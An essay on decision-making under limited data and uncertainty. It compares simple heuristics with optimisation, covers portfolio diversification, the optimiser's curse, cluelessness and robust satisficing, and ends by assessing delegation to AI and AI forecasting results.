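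The loss in accuracy was much larger when *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) used survey answers to predict household income. One small tree, equivalent to four rules, had an R² of 0.28 on new data. A combination of 500 trees reached 0.55, but writing it out would take 32,000 rules. More calculation helped here, and a person who could use the larger model would need a reason other than accuracy to prefer the small one.

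### Splitting money equally

All these tests involve predictions and count every wrong answer as equally bad. Investment is closer to the kind of choice that expected utility theory is about. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the best mix of assets for someone who cares about the average return and how much it varies. The investor needs an expected return for each asset, a measure of its variability and a measure of how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, that is 350 numbers.

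DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 versions of mean-variance optimisation with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among the N available assets. Across seven datasets of actual returns, none of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N at balancing return against risk, providing utility to investors, or limiting trading.

The 2006 draft *1/N* shows how badly optimising can go wrong. Suppose two assets both have an expected return of 8% and nearly always move together. An equal split is best, but if an investor overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, the optimising formula puts 635% of the money into it and −535% into the other. With $1,000, the investor would have to borrow and sell $5,350 worth of the second asset to buy $6,350 worth of the first.

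For US industry sectors, they measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its variability. An investor who knew the true averages and variability for the period could have achieved a monthly ratio of 0.38, but one who used the basic formula with estimates from past data would have achieved only 0.08. Splitting the money equally achieved 0.19.

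Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that the basic formula would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months for 50, before it could be expected to beat 1/N. Investors normally use 60 or 120 months. Even an investor with 250 years of returns could not safely assume that the market had worked the same way throughout.

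DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal recommended 1/N as a benchmark for cleverer methods, not as a way to invest. They argued that optimising should do better when there are few assets, a long record, and a large gain from choosing the right mix. One of the most successful of the 14 methods ignored expected returns and banned short selling (selling borrowed assets). It still optimised, but relied on fewer uncertain estimates.

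Later work has mostly questioned the need to choose between the two extremes. In 2011 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou showed that investors could do better by mixing the equal portfolio with an optimised one than by using either alone. In Chinese markets, optimising had a clear advantage with many assets, but trading costs removed most of the profit unless investors avoided short selling. Other attempts to beat 1/N consistently, by changing the amount of past data used or the holding period, have failed.

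Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, studied a similar problem, how to combine 13 forecasts of the US stock market's return. They show that equal weights are optimal if each forecast's errors have the same total overlap with those of the whole set. They then use the data to decide how far to move from optimised weights towards equal ones. One month ahead, this mixture beat a forecast based on the market's average past return, even though equal weights and optimised weights each did worse than that forecast. A year or two ahead, versions of the optimised weights did best.

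An equal split can even be the solution to an optimisation problem. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a 2012 proof about investors who choose the portfolio with the best worst-case result, given how wrong their estimates might be. As they allow for ever larger errors, that portfolio approaches an equal split (1/N). Planning for the worst case is not the same as maximising expected utility, but the proof explains why ignoring very unreliable data can be a careful choice.

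### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the highest estimate causes another problem, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 1, so it typically misses by about 1 in either direction. The highest of the three estimates will usually be too high, by 0.85 on average, and whoever chooses that project should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

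The optimizer's curse gets worse with more options. With thirty worthless projects, the best-looking one appears to be worth about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A thorough search can therefore make a person more overconfident than a brief one. The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. If the three projects' true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to the figures in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, and the chooser picks the best project 73% of the time.

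A disappointing result does not prove that the decision was bad. *The optimizer's curse* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026) makes this point, describing the curse as an overoptimistic estimate of value. If the estimates for three projects are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the projects, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

The curse does lead to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a company's projects have been worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It has studied project A carefully and estimates its value at 62, with a standard error of 5. It has barely looked at project B, which it estimates at 70, with a standard error of 20. B has the higher estimate, but much of that estimate is probably error.

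Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the company would have believed about the project before studying it. If both follow the usual bell curve, the calculation is

adjusted value = prior average + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − prior average)

Here s is the standard deviation of the projects' true values and e is the standard error of the estimate. For A, the fraction is 100/125 = 0.8, so its adjusted value is 50 + 0.8 × 12 = 59.6. For B, the fraction is 100/500 = 0.2, so its adjusted value is 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 54, and the company should choose A. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it moves each estimate towards the average, and it moves the unreliable ones furthest. If the prior is right, someone who chooses by the adjusted values will not be disappointed on average.

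Technion's *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) objects that people may not know where to get the prior. It instead recommends a form of satisficing meant to withstand errors in the estimates. The objection matters little for a company with records of forty similar projects, which can calculate the average and the spread. It matters much more when a company is doing something for the first time. A made-up prior may pull a good estimate towards the wrong number, and the formula's result doesn't show when this has happened.

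### Simple rules as extreme priors

Shrinkage would help Ana too. After four journeys, she could predict a time halfway between her own average and the city's 30 minutes. Her squared bias would then be 4 and her variance 6.25, which with noise makes a total error of 110.25. This is better than ignoring her records, which gives 116, or relying on them completely, which gives 125.

Parpart and colleagues show that the comparison between regression and simple rules has the same structure. They begin with a form of regression whose prior specifies which way each cue points and makes small weights more likely than large ones. With a weak prior, the result is close to ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, the data have less influence on the weights. The weights shrink and, because the prior treats every cue alike, become more equal. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, choosing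 by the weighted total is the same as counting cues.

Take-the-best can be derived from a different prior, which reduces the effect of overlap between cues. When this prior is infinitely strong, each cue is judged only by how well it predicts on its own. Acting on the strongest single cue then gives the same answers as take-the-best.

Parpart and colleagues tested priors across the whole range of strengths on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every data set, whatever the size of the training sample. They conclude that throwing information away is never optimal if it can be given the right weight. The simple rules did well against ordinary regression because regression fitted small samples too closely. It sometimes got the direction of a cue wrong, and it beat equal weighting once Parpart and colleagues supplied the directions. *Robust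 priors for regularized regression* later combined the two approaches directly, by shrinking the weights towards a simple rule's solution instead of towards zero.

This is consistent with Good's proof that free information never hurts, since an investor who treats an estimate from 120 months of data as exact is misusing the information.

One weakness of this reply is that the best strength varied between problems, and a person with 20 cases would have to choose it before seeing the results. People can use part of their data to test different strengths, but that leaves fewer cases to learn from. The intermediate model may also take more computation than a person can manage. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people really use simple rules or something more sophisticated that gives similar answers.

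### Matching the rule to the environment

Defenders of simple rules face a similar difficulty, since they have to know which rule to use. *Cognitive success* notes that no method of predicting the future from the past is best in every environment, so nobody can settle on one rule for good.

Researchers have found some of the conditions under which simple rules do well. Take-the-best suits problems in which each cue carries more weight than all the cues below it combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The lower cues can then never outweigh the top one, and no weighted sum can do better than take-the-best. Four of the 20 data sets had this pattern. Equal weighting suits problems with many cues, where the others can make up for a mistake on one. Early studies found that it tended to match or beat regression when the outcome was hard to predict, there were ten or fewer cases per cue, and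 the cues overlapped.

People can learn to some extent from experience which rule works better. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Their choices came to match take-the-best more often when it gave the correct answer about 90% of the time, and less often when a weighted sum did. But they had regular feedback, which a person choosing a career doesn't get.

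*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a model trained on thousands of decision problems that a language model had generated. Depending on the kind of problem, the trained model arrived at the same strategies that people use, including simple ones. This training is a form of optimising, since it searches for whatever gets good results across many problems, and the search can find a simple rule.

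Searching for a simple rule can also lead to overfitting. A manager who tries thirty rules on last year's twelve hiring decisions and keeps the highest-scoring one reintroduces the optimiser's curse, because some of that rule's score is probably due to luck. Choosing from a long list of simple rules can overfit as much as using one complicated method.

### What the results count against

Maximisers already judge methods of choosing by their results, so they can accept the first premise of the argument from performance. The evidence also supports the other premises. When data are scarce, estimating many quantities and choosing the option with the highest total can do worse than counting cues or splitting money equally. People should then use the simpler method, unless they have a better way to allow for error.

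This counts strongly against putting estimates into the expected-utility formula as if they were known facts. That isn't how the theory is meant to be used, because the probabilities should reflect everything a person believes, including how unreliable the estimates are. The investor who borrows to buy $6,350 worth of one asset is maximising expected utility only if he is sure that its return is higher. If he thinks the difference could easily be a mistake, he would maximise expected utility by staying much closer to an equal split.

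Gigerenzer would say that this makes the theory too easy to defend. Whenever optimising fails, a defender can say that the optimiser had the wrong prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to represent take-the-best as maximising an expectation, provided some values can be infinitely greater than others. If every rule can be described as maximising once it has succeeded, the theory doesn't help us find a successful rule in advance.

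That is a fair complaint about the theory as a source of advice, but it doesn't count against maximising as a standard. The contests depend on such a standard, because they rank methods by how often they are right or how much investors gain. A maximiser can also use the results. Someone with twenty cases and no other knowledge of the subject now has good reason to prefer a simple rule to ordinary regression, because the simple rule has done better in similar conditions.

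## Choosing when the possible outcomes cannot be listed

In the contests between simple rules and regression, researchers knew all the possible answers in advance. One of two cities had the higher rate of homelessness, and they could look up which. Ana doesn't know all the possible outcomes of her decision. Her table listed two futures for the start-up, growing and folding. Suppose she takes the job, and a year later a larger company buys the start-up and moves everyone to Singapore. She left this out of her table because it had never occurred to her, not because she thought it unlikely.

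The argument from unknown outcomes is about decisions like hers. If nobody can list an option's possible outcomes, that option seems to have no expected utility to compare with those of the other options.

### Savage's omelette

Savage explained his theory with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three acts and two possible states of the egg give six possible outcomes, the worst being no omelette and five wasted eggs.

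Savage called a simplified decision problem a small world. Gigerenzer defines a small world as a situation in which the agent foresees every possible future state and every consequence of each act. In a large world, the agent can't foresee them all.

Savage also warned against applying his theory everywhere. He called it "ridiculous" to try to settle now on one plan for the rest of one's life, covering every contingency, because no human being could do it. He thought people couldn't even plan a picnic that way. Gigerenzer takes him to mean that the theory is a standard only for small worlds, and not for situations where something unforeseen could happen or for problems that nobody can compute. This goes a little further than Savage, whose reason was closer to the argument from inability. Savage advised isolating a small world that one can manage and applying the theory there, so he apparently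 expected people to use it on large-world problems after simplifying them.

### Four ways of not knowing

Gigerenzer divides decisions into four kinds.

| Kind | What the agent knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | All the outcomes and their probabilities | Roulette |
| Ambiguity | All the outcomes, but not their probabilities | A slot machine with an undisclosed bias |
| Uncertainty | Only some of the outcomes | Planning a war |
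| Intractability | The whole problem, but not its best solution, which nobody can compute | Chess |

He accepts that Bayesian methods can help with ambiguity. For example, a gambler who knows nothing about a slot machine can start by treating every possible bias as equally likely and learn from each spin. But he thinks that even subjective probabilities make no sense under uncertainty, because the probabilities of all the outcomes have to add up to 1 and some of the outcomes are unknown. Optimising is then meaningless, because the problem is not fully specified.

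Economists have called some choices uncertain even when the possible outcomes can be listed. John Maynard Keynes's examples of uncertainty, in 1937, included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. Anyone can list the possible prices of copper, but they lack a good reason for thinking one price more likely than another. The argument from unknown outcomes covers both missing outcomes and missing probabilities, but a reply that works for one may not work for the other.

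Another problem with the argument is that one option can be best even when some options have no expected utility. Suppose a company is launching a product that might fail in ways nobody can imagine, and two printers offer it identical boxes, one of them for $1,000 less. The company can't work out the expected utility of either offer. But any surprises would be the same with either printer's boxes, so the company should buy the cheaper ones. A maximiser only needs to know the difference between the options. The argument is therefore stronger when each option could lead to different surprises, as Ana's two jobs could.

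### Adding "anything else" to the list

Bayesians, who hold that rational people have probabilities for whatever matters to their choices and revise them as evidence comes in, can reply that Ana should add one more outcome, "anything else". Her list is then complete by definition. Suppose she gives this catch-all a 10% chance at each job and scales down her other probabilities to make room. If a surprise has a utility of d at the firm and c at the start-up, then

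EU(firm) = 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × d = 50.4 + 0.1d

EU(start-up) = 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × c = 49.5 + 0.1c

The start-up is now better if c is more than 9 points higher than d. That is a small gap, since Ana's other utilities run from 10 to 100, and she has to judge it for events she can't describe. If she assumes that surprises are equally good at both jobs, the firm stays ahead, but start-ups probably produce more surprises. If she expects one 20% of the time at the start-up and 5% at the firm, the start-up is better when the average surprise is worth more than about 61.

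People can sometimes estimate the overall effect of surprises they cannot describe. A builder whose last forty renovations ran an average of 15% over budget, each for a different reason, can sensibly add 15% to the next estimate. Ana cannot do this because she has no such record.

Failing to think of a relevant state, act or outcome is known as unawareness, and some theorists believe that Bayesians can handle it fairly easily. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), the philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that unawareness requires only trivial changes to the rules for what a person should believe at any one time. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", in which a person who becomes aware of something new keeps the old probabilities in the same proportions. If Ana realises before choosing that a larger company might buy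 the start-up, and gives this a 20% chance, then the probabilities of growing and folding both fall from 50% to 40%.

This doesn't explain where the 20% should come from or how much Ana would mind moving to Singapore. The proportions may also be wrong. If companies mostly buy start-ups that are doing well, more of the 20% should come out of "growing" than out of "folding".

### Using a range of probabilities

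If Ana knows the outcomes but can't settle on their probabilities, she can use ranges, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. Suppose she can say only that the start-up has between a 40% and a 60% chance of growing. Its expected utility is then between 46 and 64, while the firm's is 56. Neither job is better across the whole range, so her ranking is incomplete, and she needs another rule to choose between them.

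| Rule | What Ana may do |
|---|---|
| Take a job that is best on at least one probability in the range | Take either job |
| Take a job only if it is best on every probability in the range | Take neither job |
| Take the job whose lowest expected utility is higher | Join the firm (56 against 46) |
| Weigh the lowest and highest figures, here at 40% and 60% | Join the start-up (56.8 against 56) |

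In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue that such rules break down when people are very uncertain. The first rule permits almost anything, because with a wide enough range of views about the distant future, at least one will favour skipping work to poison pigeons in the park. The second rule forbids nearly everything, because it weighs only the lowest and highest figures, which may represent suffering or happiness on an astronomical scale when the distant future is at stake.

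A range of probabilities doesn't help with the move to Singapore either, since every probability in it applies to the same incomplete list.

### Choosing a small world

Savage's approach was to simplify the problem and solve the simpler version. When Ana gives "the company grows" a utility of 100, that number has to represent the average utility of many specific futures in which the company grows. Nobody could decide anything without simplifying in this way. But a problem can be simplified in many ways, and a person has to choose one before they can maximise anything.

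Gigerenzer illustrates the danger with a puzzle by the German economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces a possible rival in each of several towns, one after another. It can fight each rival with a price war or share the market, and in any one town sharing is more profitable. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain should share. Everyone can predict this, so a price war in the second-last town would deter nobody. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain should never fight. Selten proved this, then admitted that in real life he would fight the early rivals to deter the others. His model left out the possibility that real rivals may not reason backwards from the last town.

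A modeller can try to correct for what a model omits, but past success is a poor guide to how large the correction should be. For example, if a farmer has fed a turkey every morning for n mornings, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the turkey will be fed the next day at (n + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate is about 99% after 100 mornings, and it is highest just before the farmer kills the turkey for Thanksgiving.

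Ana can always calculate an expected utility if she is willing to guess a value for surprises, pick a probability from her range and trust her model. The philosopher John Broome recommends roughly this approach to climate change, sticking with expected value and doing one's best with the numbers. But Mogensen and Thorstad explain that the option that is best on one's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. The argument from unknown outcomes shows that Ana's maximum may depend on a number she more or less made up, though it doesn't prove that she has no maximum to seek.

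### Effects on the distant future

The philosopher James Lenman objected in 2000 that anyone who judges acts by all their consequences can't list most of those consequences. Many acts affect who will be born, and those people's acts affect who is born after them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* summarise his view that the foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny fraction of the total. He argued that an adequate ethical theory has to guide us, and that consequentialism can't do so if we have no idea what the other consequences will be.

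A forum post, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, replies that the question of what matters is separate from whether we can reliably track it. This familiar distinction between a standard and a method protects consequentialism as an account of what makes acts right, but people still need some way to choose.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and then other people, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay will very likely change which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a result of the help. The effects won't fade over time, because each generation involves more people.

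The good and bad effects will not cancel out either. Suppose every later effect is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability. After 100 effects, the total is about 8 away from zero on average, and after 10,000 it is about 80 away. The unforeseen effects therefore reverse the verdict in about half of all cases, and nobody can identify those cases.

Greaves thinks the helper should nevertheless go ahead. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant who would not have been born if the helper had walked on, but as far as anyone can tell, walking on is just as likely to lead to one whom helping would have prevented. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. She calls this kind of case simple cluelessness.

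Greaves's reply relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected that principle, and it does give conflicting answers in some cases. If someone takes an unknown book from a shelf, the chance that it's red could be one half, because it is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten colours. She thinks a restricted version of the principle is safe. In the road case each possibility has an exact mirror image, which makes equal probabilities more natural than they are for the book.

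In complex cluelessness, people have evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it. Greaves's example is paying for bed nets that protect people from malaria. The nets save lives, but this also affects the size of the population, and there are reasons to think the long-run results could be good and other reasons to think they could be bad. Suppose the foreseeable benefit is 10 units and the effect on population will eventually add or subtract 1,000. If a donor puts the chance of the good effect somewhere between 49% and 51%, the expected value of that effect is between −20 and +20, and the nets are worth between −10 and +30 overall. The donor can't settle on 50% by appealing to indifference, because the reasons on each side are different.

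*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

### A billion dollars, $500 and getting out of bed

Thorstad and Mogensen think everyday choices can also involve complex cluelessness. A philosopher who gets up early might write more of her book, and the book might influence a student who later runs a country. If most of what matters lies in the distant future, the philosopher seems to have no idea whether to get up early, and she would need an enormous model of the future to find out.

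They reject gathering evidence as a solution because it is itself an act with unknown effects. They also reject assigning precise probabilities, because the choice of when to set an alarm could then depend on whether getting up early or late has a 10⁻¹⁴ or a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe, and nobody can detect differences that small. They argue that ignoring tiny probabilities would help only if people could tell which ones were below the cut-off.

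So they ask how people should decide instead of what people should do, which they find much easier to answer. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should collect a lot of evidence and model the long-run effects of different causes in detail. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation choose, or compare a few causes using rough models. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should think briefly about the day ahead and collect no evidence.

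They give two reasons for ignoring distant effects when little is at stake. Thinking about these effects takes too much effort for the likely improvement, and predicting them runs into the same variance that made regression do badly with small samples. A model of the far future needs many inputs, most of them guesses, and nobody can test its predictions.

The first reason is good, but the second is weaker than it looks, because simple methods can't be tested in these cases either. Take-the-best is well regarded because it did well in tests on cities whose figures researchers could look up. Nobody has observed how early rising affects the year 3000, so nobody has shown that people choose better by ignoring that effect. Thorstad and Mogensen don't claim to know which acts are best in these cases, so their advice depends a good deal on how sensible the three verdicts seem.

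### Acceptable in every scenario

Engineers and policy analysts talk of "deep uncertainty" when they can't rank the plausible futures by likelihood, or can't even describe them. Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of London's flood defences. Planners wanted improvements to the wall along the Thames that would last a century. Building it too low would leave historic parts of the city exposed, while building it too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead.

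Robust satisficing is one rule for such decisions. Planners who use it decide what level of performance is acceptable and choose the option that reaches it in the widest range of plausible futures. Unlike Simon's house seller, they compare all their options at once.

Suppose there are two designs, and any result of 40 or more is acceptable. The percentages are the planners' best guesses.

| Design | Small rise in sea level (60%) | Moderate rise (30%) | Large rise (10%) | Expected utility | Futures in which it is acceptable |
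|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 60 | −50 | 73 | 2 of 3 |
| High wall | 50 | 55 | 60 | 52.5 | 3 of 3 |

The low wall has a much higher expected utility, but robust satisficing selects the high one. If the chance of a large rise were above about 24%, and a small rise were still twice as likely as a moderate one, the high wall would also have the higher expected utility. Planners who can't tell whether that chance is 10% or 30% have little reason to trust the figures of 73 and 52.5.

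The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method of this kind that uses computers to generate far more than three futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. A search program selected 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent the full range, and the researchers then varied the five assumptions that mattered most. In the last step of such a study, researchers look for futures in which the favoured policy fails and, if necessary, design a better policy.

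One worry is that counting futures implicitly reintroduces probabilities. If every acceptable result in the table has a utility of 1, every other result has 0, and each future has a probability of one third, then the low wall has an expected utility of two thirds and the high wall has 1. Robust satisficing therefore amounts to maximising with cruder utilities and equal probabilities. This does no harm when one design is acceptable in every future, but when none is, the choice can depend on whether the planners treat a large rise as one future or split it into three.

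As a partial answer, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners could count the probability distributions on which an option's expected utility is acceptable, instead of counting futures. If the evidence is imprecise, no single distribution is the true one, so counting distributions isn't the same as giving each a probability of being true. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this answer works less well for futures, because exactly one future will happen.

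One argument for choosing an option that is acceptable in most cases, rather than one that is best in most cases, compares the distributions to voters. Suppose 60% of voters favour a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% favour a tax alone. The mixture wins. If a second, very similar mixture is added, the 60% may split evenly between the two, and the tax then wins with 40%. If voters can instead approve of every option they find acceptable, the two mixtures needn't take votes from each other.

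This works only if the threshold is fixed. RAND's analysts usually measure regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same future. If a regret of up to 20 points is acceptable, the two walls tie, because the high wall is 50 points worse than the low one when the sea rises only a little. Adding a third design could change the result for the first two. Mogensen and Thorstad also object that an outcome can be catastrophic even when no available option would have prevented it.

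### A rival standard or a useful method

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing, rather than maximising utility, as the standard of rational choice under these conditions. Mogensen and Thorstad take the proposal seriously but reach no firm verdict. If robust satisficing is only a method, people need evidence that it works, and the policies in question will take decades or centuries to show results. So they conclude that most of its appeal must come from intuitions about what rational choice requires. They also suspect that a way of combining the "votes" without a threshold might be better.

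*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* favours treating robust satisficing as a method for making decisions rather than a standard of rightness. Robust satisficing deliberately ignores some information, such as how badly an option fails. With a threshold of 40, results of 39 and −50 both count as failures, even though −50 is far worse. Ignoring that difference would be strange in a standard of rightness, but a method can leave things out to save work. Methods for deep uncertainty also include instructions for finding new options and building models, which a standard doesn't need.

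This is the more convincing view, but it makes the method hard to justify. Thorstad defends such methods by arguing that they often maximise expected utility after accounting for the effort and unreliability of a full Bayesian model. Checking this for the Thames would require the probabilities of the futures in which each method does badly, and the climate models weren't reliable enough to provide them.

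More computing power would help a little, because a computer can find futures that no planner had imagined, as long as they follow from the assumptions people give it. But it can't calculate how likely a large rise is when the data are insufficient. Another twenty years of measurements might narrow the range, which is a reason to build a wall that later planners can raise.

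## Delegating decisions to systems with greater computing power

If people shouldn't optimise because they think slowly and know little, perhaps they should let something faster and better informed do it for them. R. M. Hare's imaginary archangel, with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, had no use for simple principles. An AI system that came close to the archangel might have no use for them either, and the case for delegating to it would go like this:

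1. The only good reasons not to optimise are limits on information, time and computing power.
2. Some AI systems have far weaker limits of this kind than people do.
3. So those systems should optimise.
4. If they do, their choices will lead to better outcomes than people's own choices.
5. People should have each decision made in whatever way leads to the best outcomes.
6. So people should let those systems decide.

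"Optimise" has to mean using maximisation as a decision procedure here. If it meant maximisation as a standard of rightness, step 3 would not be specific to AI, because that standard already applies to everyone.

The leading AI systems of 2026 don't normally decide by listing outcomes and multiplying utilities by probabilities. Most run on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes how an AI agent works out a course of action as it goes along, using its goal, memory and observations. If such agents choose well, that is a reason to delegate decisions to them, but not evidence that calculating expected utility is a good method.

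### What more computing power changes

The argument from inability is much weaker when people can delegate decisions to computers, because step 4 only requires a system to choose better than a person would. A phone already does that when planning a delivery round. Faster computers help little with problems where the work grows exponentially with the problem's size, so no computer will be able to find the best option for some of them. Computing power also helps less when rivals have it too. If two companies negotiate through equally good systems, doubling the speed of both may not help either company.

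Greater computing power also weakens the argument that maximising takes too much time and effort. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He thinks people often rely on judgement only because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI can do the analysis instead.

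Machines still waste effort, though. Yin and Feng describe an agent that had to replace one icon on a web page with another, a two-line change. It spent several minutes re-reading the icon library and the rest of the project, which it had edited many times before. They measure this waste by comparing the effort an agent uses with the least effort needed to do the task reliably. In a small trial with a real language model, the waste was smaller than in their simulation but still present. So even a fast machine needs some way of deciding when to stop thinking, and bounded optimality was originally proposed for machines.

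The argument from performance depends more on data than on speed. After four journeys to work, the average of Ana's records has a variance of 25, whatever computer she uses to calculate it. A computer could help her decide how far to trust that average, but it can't supply more journeys. It may find other data. According to Telling the Future, one firm's agent read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. A system that compares more options is also more exposed to the optimiser's curse, unless it corrects its estimates.

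Computing power makes the least difference to the argument from unknown outcomes. A language model would probably have told Ana that a larger company might buy the start-up. Her list of possible outcomes would then be longer, but she still couldn't know that it was complete.

### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists were comparing people with mechanical methods long before computers were powerful. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, for example on how students would do in training or whether prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did about as well as the experts, or better, in all but one of the studies.

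Later evidence mostly supports this. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 comparisons of formulas with expert judgement in medicine and psychology. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of them, depending on the method of analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared the predictions of human judges with those of formulas. In one comparison, judges predicted graduate students' marks from a set of facts about each student. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual marks, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. Formulas that gave the facts random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

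A formula with random weights hardly optimises anything, so its advantage must come from something else, and one likely source is consistency. The formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a judge's answer may change if they are tired or have just read an outstanding application. Lucia Reisch of Cambridge Judge Business School likewise gives lower inconsistency, or "noise", as one reason algorithms often outperform experts. She adds that an algorithm trained on biased data will probably reproduce the bias.

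These results support delegation, but greater computing power isn't the reason, since anyone could work out Dawes's formulas on paper. People also still have the important job of choosing which facts to include and judging whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought that experts were good at this but bad at combining the facts.

Meehl saw one case in which an expert should overrule a formula. If the formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and his doctor says the professor has just broken his leg, the expert should lower the estimate. But in a 1989 review, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and usually do worse than they would by following it every time.

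### The stable-world claim

Gigerenzer accepts that algorithms beat people at many tasks, but in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) he argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty.

One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the number of flu-related visits to doctors from what people searched for. It missed the swine flu of 2009, which spread outside the usual season. Google's engineers revised it, and it later overestimated flu for most of two years. Gigerenzer and three colleagues found that a much simpler rule, which predicts that the rate of visits will equal the latest one reported, would have had about half the average error of Google Flu Trends.

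A 2024 business simulation also fits his claim. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, AI "chief executives" of a car company designed successful products and cut costs faster than people did, but failed when the market changed unexpectedly. The models in that study are now more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

Forecasting tournaments give a more recent test. The forecasting site Metaculus asks AI systems, or "bots", and a team of ten professional forecasters for probabilities on the same questions. Its questions in early 2026 included how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

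100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question for each season. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. The right-hand column shows what each score would mean if the professionals had given the correct answer a probability of 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
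|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 was a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. In spring, Metaculus had picked the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't have helped a bot get onto the team. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

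AI systems have also done well in other contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had likely matched people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants in a seasonal contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers can also improve a bot by giving it only the information available on some past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

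Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to the July claim. The human forecasts used for that claim date from July 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. Some AI systems may also rely on betting markets. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its input. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are reasonable. They apply less to the tie at Metaculus, where the professionals forecast at about the same time as the bots and could discuss each question.

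The tournaments are evidence against a strong version of Gigerenzer's claim. AI now predicts events such as whether a company will file to list its shares about as well as the best human forecasters do, and these events aren't stable and repetitive like spins of a roulette wheel.

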